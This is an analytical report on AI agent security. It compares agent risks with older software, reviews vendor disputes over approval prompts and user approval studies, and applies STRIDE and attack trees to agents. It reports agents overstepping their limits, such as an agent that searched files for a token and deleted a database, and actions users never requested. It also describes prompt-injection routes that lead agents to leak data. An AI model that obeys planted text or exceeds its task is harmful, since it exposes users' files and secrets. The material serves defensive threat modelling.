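The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an overview of more than 80 replies, reports that the most common position was to extend NIST's existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who took this position. The overview also finds that commenters treated agents as categorically different from traditional software, so most of the field seems to hold both views.

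Even the strongest advocates of novelty concede that some of the risk is familiar. Li and colleagues call agents the "latest and perhaps most severe instance" of a problem that returns with each generation of computing, and they recommend the design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. Hayum and colleagues say that many of the underlying security questions are not new. By contrast, Microsoft's OpenClaw article says that agents shift the security boundary, because whoever decides what to do may not be the one who acts. These statements are too general to settle the question, so it helps to compare each claimed difference with its closest precedent.

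| Claimed difference | Closest older case | What kept the older case manageable | Kind or degree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and data arrive mixed | Database queries, document macros | Software could tell the two apart | Kind |
| Behaviour chosen at run time | Scripts that a web page loads from elsewhere | A known origin and limited authority | Degree |
| No fixed task | Phone apps, general-purpose desktop programs | A developer's list of permissions, or a person choosing each action | Degree |
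| Machine speed | Scripts, trading algorithms | Automatic limits | Degree |
| Past tests give little assurance | Regression testing | Engineers could read the code | Kind |

### Instructions mixed with data

A website that looks up customers by name might build a database query by pasting the visitor's text into a template. A visitor who types a fragment of the query language instead of a name can change what the query does. This attack is called SQL injection. The standard fix is a *prepared statement*. The site sends the query first, with a blank for the name, and the database works out the query's structure before it receives the visitor's text, so the text can only fill the blank.

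Macros have a similar history. A macro is a small program inside a Word document, and viruses spread this way in the 1990s. But Word stores macros separately from the text, so it can recognise them. This allowed Microsoft to block macros in files from the internet, which Office has done by default since 2022.

In both cases, software determined what was an instruction at a definite point, so engineers could apply the fix there. A language model has no such point. Li and colleagues describe its adherence to the role labels on messages as "a learned convention rather than a hard security guarantee".

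An agent sometimes has to follow a stranger's instructions, such as the documentation for an online service, whereas a database never has to treat a customer's surname as a command. Even separating instructions from data perfectly would not stop some attacks, because false data can do harm without being an instruction, for instance by supplying the wrong account number for a payment.

The older fixes were incomplete too. After no-execute memory arrived, attackers learned to chain together pieces of code already in the program. But no-execute memory did always stop processors from running injected data in protected memory, whereas training a model to resist injection only makes successful attacks less frequent.

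Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* illustrates this difference by comparing today's AI agents to Windows 95. Windows 95 let any program do almost anything to any data on the computer, and viruses flourished. Microsoft couldn't fix it without breaking thousands of programs, so it moved its users to a different operating system over several years. It could do that because computer scientists in 1995 already knew how to design a secure operating system. Nobody knows how to design a general-purpose AI agent that is secure in the same sense.

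Li and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both describe CaMeL, one partial solution that restores the old separation between instructions and data outside the model. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted material, and an interpreter tracks where each value came from and prevents untrusted values from influencing privileged operations.

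This approach works best when someone can plan the steps before reading anything. "Email this week's report to my manager" is such a task, while "find out why the build fails" usually isn't. The risk is therefore different in kind for agents like the one on the example laptop, where a single model reads strangers' text and also decides what to do next, though a future design might remove that difference.

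### Behaviour chosen at run time

Programs have long run code that their developers never saw. When a browser opens a news site, the page may load scripts from advertisers and video services that the site's owner did not write and that may have changed since yesterday. Plug-ins also add outside code to a program. In both cases, an analyst who looks only at the original program can't predict what it will do.

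*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this risk to that of running untested code, but explains that agents lack safeguards that browsers have. A browser normally loads a script from a stated web address over an encrypted connection, so it knows where the script came from, and it can run the script in a restricted frame with little authority. An agent that picks up an instruction while reading has no dependable record of the instruction's source and no smaller set of permissions for carrying it out. The site's owner also chose which scripts to include, whereas an agent's user often doesn't know what the agent will read.

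Both protections are missing largely because agents mix instructions with data. If an agent could isolate each new instruction and identify its author, it could also restrict what that instruction was allowed to do, as a browser does. Choosing behaviour at run time adds little to the problem by itself, because a program that downloads and runs arbitrary code already has an unlimited range of behaviour.

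For accidents, the difference is somewhat larger. Somebody wrote the steps in a downloaded script, even if the person running it never read them, but nobody wrote the steps by which the PocketOS agent searched unrelated files for a token and then deleted a database. Older software, such as chess programs and route planners, can also work out its own steps toward a goal, but it chooses from a short list of possible moves. An agent with a shell has a vastly longer list. This is a big difference, but one of degree, because no clear line separates the two.

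### No fixed task

Phone permissions work because each app has a fairly fixed job. The developer picks the permissions that the job needs, so a flashlight app that requests access to the user's contacts looks suspicious.

An agent has no fixed job, because the user sets the task and may change it halfway through. This makes agents look new compared with phone apps.

But phone apps don't represent all older software. Desktop shells, web browsers and spreadsheets with macros have no fixed task either, so they have generally run with all of their user's permissions. That was tolerable because a person chose most of the individual actions. Companies have faced a similar problem with employees. Nobody can list every file an accountant will need next year, so companies grant permissions to the role of accountant and accept that these won't exactly match what the work requires. Li and colleagues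 suggest starting with role-based permissions for agents, combined with a cap on the total risk an agent may take.

The missing task description therefore makes least privilege less precise, but not impossible. An agent that only fixes code could still use an account with no access to the tax returns. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting permissions for each task and revoking them afterwards, but notes that this is awkward for recurring work, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

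### Machine speed under controls built for people

Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds in one incident. A one-line shell command could have deleted them faster, so damage on this scale does not require an AI.

Hayum and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when the US stock market lost nearly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, partly because of high-speed trading algorithms. The algorithms had some discretion and reacted to one another in ways their designers had not planned, and human supervisors could not keep up. Regulators responded by adding automatic trading pauses for individual shares. An agent's owner can set similar limits, such as a cap on how many files the agent may delete in a minute.

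Hayum and colleagues fear that networks of agents could do more damage, because they would be less predictable and have more authority. That is plausible, but it would be a larger version of something that has already happened, so the difference is one of degree.

An agent can act as fast as a script and improvise like a disloyal employee, so a company can't count on human slowness or a script's fixed steps to contain the damage. The company therefore needs tighter limits, but of a familiar kind.

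### What past tests are worth

Engineers rely heavily on regression testing, which means rerunning the same tests after every change to a program to check that nothing has broken. Hayum and colleagues contrast this with testing agents, and say that developers can exhaustively test the decision boundaries of traditional software.

Even ordinary code usually can't be tested on every input. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to try. Engineers trust the function because they can read the code and see that it treats all pairs in the same way, so a few well-chosen tests stand in for the rest.

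A model offers no such reading. Its parameters are visible to its developer, but they don't reveal which inputs it treats alike. Without that, testers have to rely on statistics. If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below p only when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means that n has to be about 3/p.

According to the Technology Policy Institute, a submission from Princeton argues that critical infrastructure needs reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%. Demonstrating the lower figure by testing takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and demonstrating the higher one takes about 300,000. The result would hold only for tasks like those tested, and the testers would have to start again when the developer replaced the model. It would be even less informative about attacks, because an attacker looks for cases the testers left out.

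Removing a model's randomness would not make an agent much safer, though people often blame the risk on models responding differently to the same input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a model with a fixed output for each input can still take a forbidden action when an attacker changes the wording.

The lack of readable code makes AI models different in kind from ordinary software, and it affects repairs as well as tests. But image classifiers had the same problem a decade ago, and attackers repeatedly got past the defences built into them too. The problem matters more with agents because they connect an unreadable model to a shell and a mailbox.

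### Where established architectures do not fit

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the most systematic case for the view that this is a familiar risk, but it also contains the strongest qualification of that view. In a section title, it states that agentic systems "do not map naturally to established security architectures".

In the standard architecture, an untrusted program must request permission for anything sensitive. A component called the *reference monitor* checks each request against a written policy and allows or refuses it. The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for this to be secure, including the monitor, the policy and the operating system. Engineers try to keep it small and predictable. The researchers identify three reasons why this architecture does not fit AI agents neatly, even though it allows the untrusted program to be completely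 unpredictable.

Policies change with the task. Suppose the developer asks the agent to fix the build. A sensible policy would let it read the project, run the tests and contact the server that supplies software packages. If the agent then finds that the fault is in another team's library, the policy is too narrow and somebody has to widen it. If the agent can widen it by itself, so can an attacker who influences the agent.

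The researchers want software to translate the user's request into a formal policy. The translation is correct if the request and the policy agree about whether to allow each action in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the request is ambiguous. For example, "Don't share anything sensitive" depends on what counts as sensitive, which the user has probably never written down. Existing systems typically ask a language model to do the translation and don't verify the result.

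A second model can interpret a vague request when deciding whether each action is acceptable, but it is an unpredictable guard. It becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the whole design depends on that base being predictable. Nobody can prove that the guard meets an exact specification of what it should allow, because no such specification exists. An attacker can also write text that deceives both the working model and the guard.

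Like older security alarms, a guard that looks for attacks can also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare, a problem Li and colleagues call the base-rate fallacy. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 items, of which 10 are hostile, and its guard catches 90% of hostile items while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Only 9 of its roughly 109 alarms will be real. Discarding everything it flags would throw away about 100 useful pages and messages, and asking the user about each one would soon teach them to approve them without reading.

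**High-level intent is far from low-level actions.** Ordinary computers have layers, and each layer enforces the rules it has the information to apply. The operating system controls which files a browser may write, but the browser controls which cookies go to which website, because the operating system has no information about what a cookie is for. An agent goes straight from "sort out my expenses" to a series of shell commands and web requests. The layer that runs those commands can't check whether they serve the user's request, because only the untrusted model has that context. The researchers call this the *semantic gap*.

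Complete mediation is also difficult, because an agent usually has several ways to do the same thing. A developer who stops the agent from contacting strangers through the mail tool must also stop it from doing so through the shell, the browser and every connected service, and the action is represented differently in each.

The old architecture is still useful despite these problems. The operating system can exactly enforce a rule that no process may write to the backups, because the rule doesn't depend on what the user intends. The architecture works well for actions that an agent should never take, but badly for actions that are right in one task and wrong in another, such as sending a file to someone outside the company.

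### What depends on the label

Standards bodies have to decide whether to revise their definitions. US guidance on handling cybersecurity incidents uses a definition from federal law, under which an incident endangers information or systems "without lawful authority". Anthropic argues in its reply to NIST that this definition does not fit an agent that harms its user while staying within its permissions. All seven example incidents in the guidance begin with "an attacker". Microsoft, whose researchers compare OpenClaw to untrusted code, made a similar point to NIST, according to the Technology Policy Institute.

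The gap is probably narrower than Anthropic suggests. The second part of the legal definition covers violations of security policies and acceptable-use rules, so an organisation can bring many such cases within the definition by writing a rule against them. One of Anthropic's examples is an agent that is barred from the personnel system but works out salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. Database researchers have studied this problem, which they call inference, since the 1970s. Still, an organisation can't write a rule for every route an agent might find, and incident reports would be easier to compare if there were a word for harm that occurs without a malfunction.

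People who see the risk as familiar favour spending on protections a company can buy now, such as separate machines, separate accounts and backups, while those who see it as new favour funding research into separating instructions from data, translating requests into policies and measuring reliability. The owner of a single laptop should spend on the available protections, because they limit the damage whatever caused it. A government research agency has more reason to fund the research, since no individual user can solve those problems.

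Whether the risk is familiar or new also affects which threat-modelling method an analyst chooses. The comparisons above support using an existing method and adding to it where the two differences of kind matter, rather than starting again. The analyst would treat every text the agent reads as a possible instruction, and would not accept a clean test record as proof that an action can't happen.

Liability is the least settled of these questions. Suppose a planted web page leads the laptop's agent to leak the company's source code. If running an agent is like running untrusted code, the developer's employer may ask why anyone ran one on a work computer against published advice. If the agent has a new kind of defect, the focus moves to the company that sold it as a tool for reading web pages. Each description suits somebody, so it matters who is using it. Microsoft calls running OpenClaw "a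 trust decision" about what the owner is prepared to expose. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, describes security as a responsibility shared among developers, deployers, tool providers and users. In negligence cases, though, courts commonly ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and after years of public warnings about prompt injection, both the seller and the employer would find it hard to argue that it wasn't.

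## Is a harmful action outside the threat model if the user approved it?

An action the user approved can fall outside the vendor's threat model and still belong in the user's. A vendor uses its threat model partly to decide which reports to treat as flaws in its product. Users want to know how they could lose their files, including through actions they approved.

Approval matters more for an agent with full user permissions than for most software, because little else separates an attack from ordinary use. Normally a security flaw lets somebody do something they couldn't do before. If B is the set of things an attacker can do before the attack and A the set afterwards, there is a flaw when

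A ⊄ B,

meaning that A contains something B does not. A website visitor who becomes an administrator is an example. The agent on the example laptop never gains anything in this way, but a stranger who wrote a repository does. Before the attack they could only put text in a folder, and afterwards they can act as the developer. If the developer's approval gave them that power, it was already in B and nobody crossed a boundary. If the approval doesn't count, the same event is a break-in.

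### The disputes of 2026

In early 2026, Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, reported to six makers of coding assistants that their approval prompts could misdescribe the change a user was approving. The vendors disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, AWS, Google and Cursor treated it as one and issued fixes. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had not released a fix when Wiz published its findings in July. Anthropic called the case "outside our threat model" because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit.

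SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* reports that Anthropic also said it had added protections against such attacks before Wiz's report arrived. The two statements are compatible, since a vendor can harden its product against something it doesn't consider a vulnerability. But the label matters to security teams, who use CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to find machines that need an update. Cursor's flaw received a CVE entry, and a change that a vendor makes without one is much easier for those teams to miss.

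Anthropic had taken a similar position in May, when the security firm Adversa AI criticised the question that coding tools ask when a user opens a new folder. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* says that Anthropic declined Adversa's report. In Anthropic's view, choosing "Yes, I trust this folder" is consent to everything the project contains, including any outside tools the project sets up. Adversa left it to Anthropic to decide what to call a vulnerability, but told SecurityWeek that users were not making an informed decision and that this was "not a close question".

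### Who answers for the choice?

The vendor argues that it can't be responsible for every choice a user makes. Only the developer using the tool knows whether a repository came from a colleague or a stranger, and whether overwriting a file would be a disaster or is what the task requires. Nobody reports a vulnerability in a shell because it ran a destructive command that its user typed. A vendor that accepted responsibility for every approved action would have to block a lot of legitimate work. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio goes further, saying that "the vendor is never the answer" and that the organisation that switched the agent on is responsible for what it does.

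Wiz argues that consent requires accurate information. If the approval prompt describes one change and the agent makes another, the user has approved only the one described.

Wiz is right about inaccurate prompts, because the vendor's software writes the prompt and the user usually has no other view of what is about to happen. Anthropic's defence requires the user to have approved the edit that the agent made, but they approved a different one. The defence is also somewhat inconsistent with Anthropic's bug bounty rules from May 2026, in which Anthropic still welcomed reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompt for commands, although it warned that many would be duplicates because it was already working on a general fix. The rule concerns commands rather than edits, but a misleading prompt undermines the user's ability to decide about as much as a missing one does.

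Folder trust is a harder case because the question put to the user is accurate but incomplete. The user has to answer it before looking inside the folder, and a "yes" covers things they may not know a project can contain. A vendor can't judge the intentions of every repository's author, but it can limit what a "yes" covers. Adversa suggested that Claude Code ignore project settings that approve the project's own tools and permissions, and accept such settings only from outside the repository. Trusting a folder would then no longer let a stranger answer later permission prompts for the developer. Companies can already impose something similar through centrally managed settings, though Adversa says it has rarely seen them do so.

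### The older rule about code that already runs as the user

Software companies have long rejected reports of attacks that only work if the attacker can already run code under the victim's account. Raymond Chen, a veteran Microsoft engineer, has written about many such reports on his blog. The companies' reasoning is sound, because a malicious program running as the user can read the user's files directly and gains no further access by making the word processor read them.

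OpenClaw applies this rule to plugins. It trusts an installed plugin as much as any other code on the machine, so a security report has to show that the plugin bypassed a boundary; malicious behaviour alone is not enough. This is harsh on someone who installed a plugin advertised as a video downloader, but it is consistent with how people treat other software. The rule also fits the Nx malware, which was already running under its victims' accounts when it called their agents.

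The argument that no boundary was crossed doesn't fit text from a web page or a file in a repository. Whoever wrote that text has no code running on the user's laptop until the agent acts on it. Anyone who makes the argument has to assume that the text became the user's own instruction, which is the point in dispute.

Vendors often exclude these attacks anyway. OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection that don't also show a way around its policies, login checks or sandbox. Willison noted that in November 2025 Google told one researcher that a reported problem in its coding tool Antigravity was intended behaviour. Google also listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues that did not qualify for a reward. Yet it fixed the misleading prompts that Wiz found in the same product. One plausible reason is that engineers know how to correct a misleading prompt but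 not how to make a model immune to manipulation.

A security team can reasonably sort reports by what engineers can fix, but this is a bad way for users to decide what to worry about, because an attack with no fix is more dangerous to them. A developer who copied OpenClaw's list of exclusions into a threat model for the laptop would leave out the attack that began with a web page about a build error.

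### What vendors say they assume

Vendors are fairly open in their documentation about how little their approval systems guarantee. The table draws on Anthropic's security page for Claude Code, Cursor's *Agent Security*, Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* and OpenClaw's trust model. Visual Studio Code is Microsoft's code editor, which runs GitHub's Copilot agent and others.

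| Product | Whom or what the user has to trust | How approval works | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Each new folder, through a dialog | A classifier reviews actions by default; in manual mode the user does | An approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can |
| Cursor | Workspaces, but the trust check is off by default | Shell commands need approval by default; most edits to project files do not | The approval settings are "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary" |
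| Visual Studio Code | Each folder; agents stay off until the user trusts it | The user confirms some actions; rules and saved approvals allow others | Trusting something doesn't certify that it is safe |
| OpenClaw | A single operator or a team whose members trust one another | By default, commands run on the host without a prompt | Approvals protect the operator's intentions, not one hostile user from another |

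The first row matters a good deal on the example laptop. If the developer approves a command that runs the project's tests, those tests can write to any file in the account unless a sandbox stops them. The developer might not expect this, because in manual mode Claude Code asks before its file tools write outside the project folder.

Folder trust is older than agents. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* describes it as a choice about whether the editor and its extensions may run a project's code without explicit approval. With agents, trusting a folder can also start external tools that the project has configured. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* therefore advises people to inspect a project's tasks and tool settings before trusting it, and to check the actual commands and paths in a request instead of relying on the agent's explanation. This advice is good,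 but it doesn't help when the request itself is wrong.

Cursor recommends opening untrusted repositories in a basic text editor, because its restricted mode breaks the AI features. This advice is safe and honest, but it rules out using the agent to examine unfamiliar code.

OpenClaw assumes a single trusted operator, and its developers treat anyone who can change the program's configuration as a trusted operator. As in the Amp case, an agent without a sandbox can generally change the configuration files itself, so a stranger whose text steers the agent may end up in a position that the developers regard as trusted. OpenClaw also promises on its security programme page that "Nothing is out of scope", while its trust model lists types of report that it closes without action. The two don't strictly conflict, because the promise introduces a list of products and the exclusions concern kinds of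 finding, but a user who read only the promise would misunderstand the scope.

Anthropic's assumptions about user approval have shifted as its product has changed. In an August 2026 version of its security page, Anthropic told users that they were responsible for reviewing code and commands before approving them. The November version omits that sentence and describes auto mode as the normal starting mode. Most actions now run without individual approval, so "the user approved the edit" is no longer a defence for them. Anthropic could argue that the user consented to the mode. Its bug bounty rules already hold users responsible for the results if they enable a different setting, which accepts file edits automatically. The argument is weaker for a default, because someone who never changed the setting may not know it exists.

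### How carefully do people read approval requests?

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying close attention after approving many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives it as a reason for replacing most prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were fine. Users' settings are more revealing, because 62% of users had either turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

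Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and missed only six that the testers refused.

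To match the classifier, people would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did, and the study's setting probably doesn't explain a gap that large. People may well do better at their own computers, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default, so they may understate how well people do.

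Developers' own accounts are more flattering. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

| What practitioners reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Reading requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skimming them | 33.6% |
| Approving by default | 20.6% |
| Having become less careful over time | 33.6% |
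| Checking requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

The sample came partly from the researchers' contacts and social media, and people tend to overstate their own diligence. Still, the last figure suggests that practitioners do pay some attention, but try to save it for requests that look dangerous. They can therefore miss dangerous requests that look routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. Approval was automatic in 80 of them and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine and doesn't show what the script does.

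People who don't write software may face a different problem, because they can understand a request and still approve something they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, and participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time.

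Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. Participants reported a strong sense of control under every design.

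Some of these approvals were probably genuine consent. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Genuine consent is harder to assume for reading private messages, which 35% of the first group and 74% of those asked in the second approved. The money and messages weren't real, so the exact rates may not carry over to daily life. But the study separates whether the task called for an action from whether somebody clicked "yes" to it, and vendors tend to merge these two questions.

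Anthropic's data from real use also shows that harmful actions the user never asked for get through manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The comparison is rough because a model did the grading and users weren't assigned to modes at random. The AI Now Institute, which carried out the Friendly Fire attack, likewise argues that human oversight is not enough where people work under time pressure.

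For the example laptop, "the developer reviews every command" is therefore a poor assumption. At the rate in Anthropic's experiment, an attack that needs one approval would get it about 86% of the time. Requiring three separate approvals would reduce this only to 0.864³, or about 64%, even if the developer judged each one independently. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for being clumsy rather than dangerous, but plans are rare and describe something the user has an opinion about. The developer would do better to keep approval for a few decisions of that kind, such as publishing code or deleting a database, and to assume that they would approve any other request.

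## How well do the established threat-modelling methods fit agents?

The established threat-modelling methods still work on AI agents, but analysts have to apply them differently. STRIDE, the best-known method, can miss the most important attack on the example laptop unless the analyst draws the author of each text as a separate party. Attack trees help test whether a control is worth having, but nobody can list every branch for an agent. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which comes from safety engineering, covers accidents without an attacker. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of these methods on agents, so the evidence is mostly worked examples.

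### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

A *data-flow diagram* shows how information moves through a system. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) lists its four elements: processes, data stores, external entities and data flows. Analysts usually add lines for the trust boundaries. On the example laptop, the harness and the tools are processes, the documents and keys are data stores, and the developer is an external entity. The AI model is also a process, usually running on its maker's servers. Drawing it there shows that whatever the agent reads from the disk also goes to another company, which is easy to forget.

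STRIDE is a checklist of six threats that analysts apply to the diagram. *TRACE* (2026), which surveys the common methods, credits it to Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg at Microsoft and pairs each threat with the property it violates:

| Threat | Property it violates | What it finds on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger who messages the agent from a colleague's stolen chat account |
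| Tampering | Integrity | A false note in the agent's memory |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (proof of who did what) | Logs that can't show whether the developer or the agent sent a message |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A private key in an outgoing web request |
| Denial of service | Availability | An agent stuck in a loop that uses up the month's budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Apparently nothing, because the agent already has all the developer's rights |

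Checking every element for all six threats takes a long time, so analysts often use a fixed list of threats for each type of element. They check processes for all six, data stores and data flows for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and external entities for spoofing and repudiation. For a diagram with 10 processes, 7 stores, 27 flows and 2 external entities, this reduces the number of checks from 276 to 166. A variant called STRIDE-per-interaction considers the sender and receiver of each flow together. It suits agents better because the danger of a text depends on who wrote it and what its reader can do.

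### Where the first five categories mislead

*Spoofing* leads analysts to look for false identities, but the attack that began with a web page about a build error didn't need one. The page really came from the attacker's site, and a stronger login check on the developer's account would not have stopped the agent from reading it. The category is more useful for analysing tools, since an attacker can give a malicious tool nearly the same name as a real one.

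*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injection as *tampering*. This makes sense when an attacker alters somebody else's page or the agent's memory, but not when attackers put the injection on their own websites, where they may write whatever they like. In that case, the usual remedies for tampering, checksums and digital signatures, would only prove that the page arrived exactly as the attacker wrote it.

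A payment system shows the same limit. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) studied a Google protocol that lets shopping agents pay with signed authorisations. In one of their demonstrations, a user asks for a camera costing at most $50. The merchant's catalogue includes a claim that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. The agent adopts that ceiling, and a second agent with loosened checking rules does not object. The user approves, the merchant charges $80, and every signature is valid.

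*Repudiation* usually means that somebody falsely denies an action. With an agent, the developer may honestly not know who sent a message. Signing every action with the developer's key would not help if the agent can use it too, because a signature proves only that someone or something used the key.

*Information disclosure* is the STRIDE category that best fits data theft, but an analyst who checks each element separately can miss the theft. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) illustrates this with EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that needed no click from the victim. Access to the mailbox required a login, the system filtered the text it retrieved, and the tools had permission checks. Schneider concludes that "if you STRIDE each component, an EchoLeak-style attack looks compliant", whereas applying STRIDE to the whole path exposes it.

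Schneider wrote the component checks for this illustration himself, and a more suspicious analyst could have marked the mailbox as failing by asking what happens when an email contains instructions. But checking components separately can still miss threats that arise between them, and this weakness is not specific to AI. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cites an application of STRIDE to a test system for power-grid measurements, which came with the same warning.

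*Denial of service* prompts analysts to look for overload. They would find the attack described in *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), in which a web page leads an agent to run a database query that pairs every booking with every other booking and takes down the booking site. They are less likely to think of deleted files, although those are unavailable too. Deletion could also count as tampering, but both categories suggest an attacker, so analysts can miss files deleted by mistake.

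### Who gains privileges when the agent already has them all?

Elevation of privilege normally means that a user or program gains rights it did not have, as when an ordinary account becomes an administrator. If the diagram contains only the developer, the agent and the data stores, none of them gains rights, so the analyst marks the category as not applicable.

*STRIDE-AI* (2026) fills the gap by treating elevation of privilege as *jailbreaking*, or getting a model to ignore its safety rules. That works for a chatbot whose main protection is refusing to answer certain questions. But the build-error attack needs no jailbreak, because collecting settings and sending them to a support address looks like ordinary troubleshooting.

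A better solution is to add the people who write what the agent reads. Li and colleagues already treat outside content providers and the suppliers of components, such as skills, as separate classes of adversary. Each becomes an external entity in the diagram, with its own rights:

| Author of the text | Rights on the laptop beforehand | What the author gains if the agent obeys |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything in the account | Nothing |
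| A colleague in chat | None, though they may already have the company's source code | The developer's documents, keys and logins |
| The owner of a web page | None | Everything in the account |
| The author of a downloaded repository | None until somebody runs the code | Everything in the account |
| The author of a skill | None until somebody installs it | Everything in the account |

Elevation of privilege therefore applies to nearly every data flow that brings text to the model. This category contains the main threat, although it first appeared empty.

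The analyst has to draw authors rather than websites in the diagram, because each post on a forum page can have a different author. Drawing every author would be pointless, so the analyst can group those who need the same access to put text in front of the agent, such as anyone who can open a free account. The agent's memory also needs an arrow, because a stranger is still the author of anything the agent saved to its notes from their page.

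No dependable check exists at the obvious place for a trust boundary, between strangers' text and the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead treats the model as untrusted and puts the check at the "action boundary", the interfaces for opening files, running commands, using the network and saving lasting changes. On the laptop, this boundary runs between the model and its tools. The analyst can then ask, for each request that crosses it, what would happen if a stranger had written that request.

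The diagram should also include the companies that build the agent, since they write its standing instructions. In *Google's approach to AI Agents*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack notes that Google defines alignment as matching an agent's actions to the user's intent. He asks whose interests the agent would serve if a travel company used Google's model to sell him a ticket. Merging the company with the user in the diagram can hide conflicts between their interests.

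### Attack trees

STRIDE produces a list of threats, whereas an *attack tree* shows how smaller steps combine into one. Bruce Schneier described the method in 1999. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the analyst divides it into sub-goals that are either alternatives (OR) or all necessary (AND). Here is a short tree for the laptop, with an extra branch for accidents:

- Private documents leave the laptop (OR)
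  - An outsider steals them (AND)
    - The outsider's text steers the agent: through a web page, a repository or a chat message (OR)
    - The agent opens the documents: with the file tool or a shell command (OR)
    - The agent sends them out: in a web request, a code push or a chat reply (OR)
  - The agent discloses them by mistake (OR)
    - It attaches the wrong file to a chat reply
    - It pushes a private folder along with the code

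The tree contains 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 routes for theft and two for accidents. Its main use is to show whether a control would make a difference. Van hamme and colleagues did this for a realistic but invented case, in which a developer runs a booking website and uses OpenClaw to answer customers' emails. They identified nine harmful outcomes and rated eight of them high impact.

In one of these outcomes, a malicious customer hides instructions in an email attachment to steal other customers' records. The attack needs two things, control of the agent and a way to send the data out. The researchers rate the likelihood of each route as 1 (low), 2 (moderate) or 3 (high). Among alternatives they take the highest rating, because an attacker will choose the easiest route. Among necessary steps they take the lowest, and they multiply the result by an impact rating of 1 to 3. With default settings, the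 risk is

min(3, 3) × 3 = 9,

which is the maximum. Next they put the agent's shell in a sandbox without network access. This blocks the shell route, but the risk is still 9. The agent can still send email, and it can put the data in the address of an image that the developer's chat app loads automatically. The risk falls only when they also restrict who can receive email and remove data-carrying links from chat messages:

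min(3, 1) × 3 = 3.

A developer without the tree might have turned on the sandbox and done nothing else. But the researchers assigned the ratings by judgement and did not attack a running system. Taking the highest rating also ignores the number of routes. If three independent ways of sending data each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

MATRA, their method, identifies assets early and traces attacks back from the possible damage. Shostack is wary of this kind of approach. In *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, on the same blog, he criticises a chatbot-written threat model for beginning with assets and likely attackers, when modern threat modelling starts with his four questions. The chatbot's "assets" also mix targets, attack methods and consequences. His objection to starting with assets applies less to MATRA, which first establishes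 what the system is by drawing a data-flow diagram.

### Routes that are not in the tree

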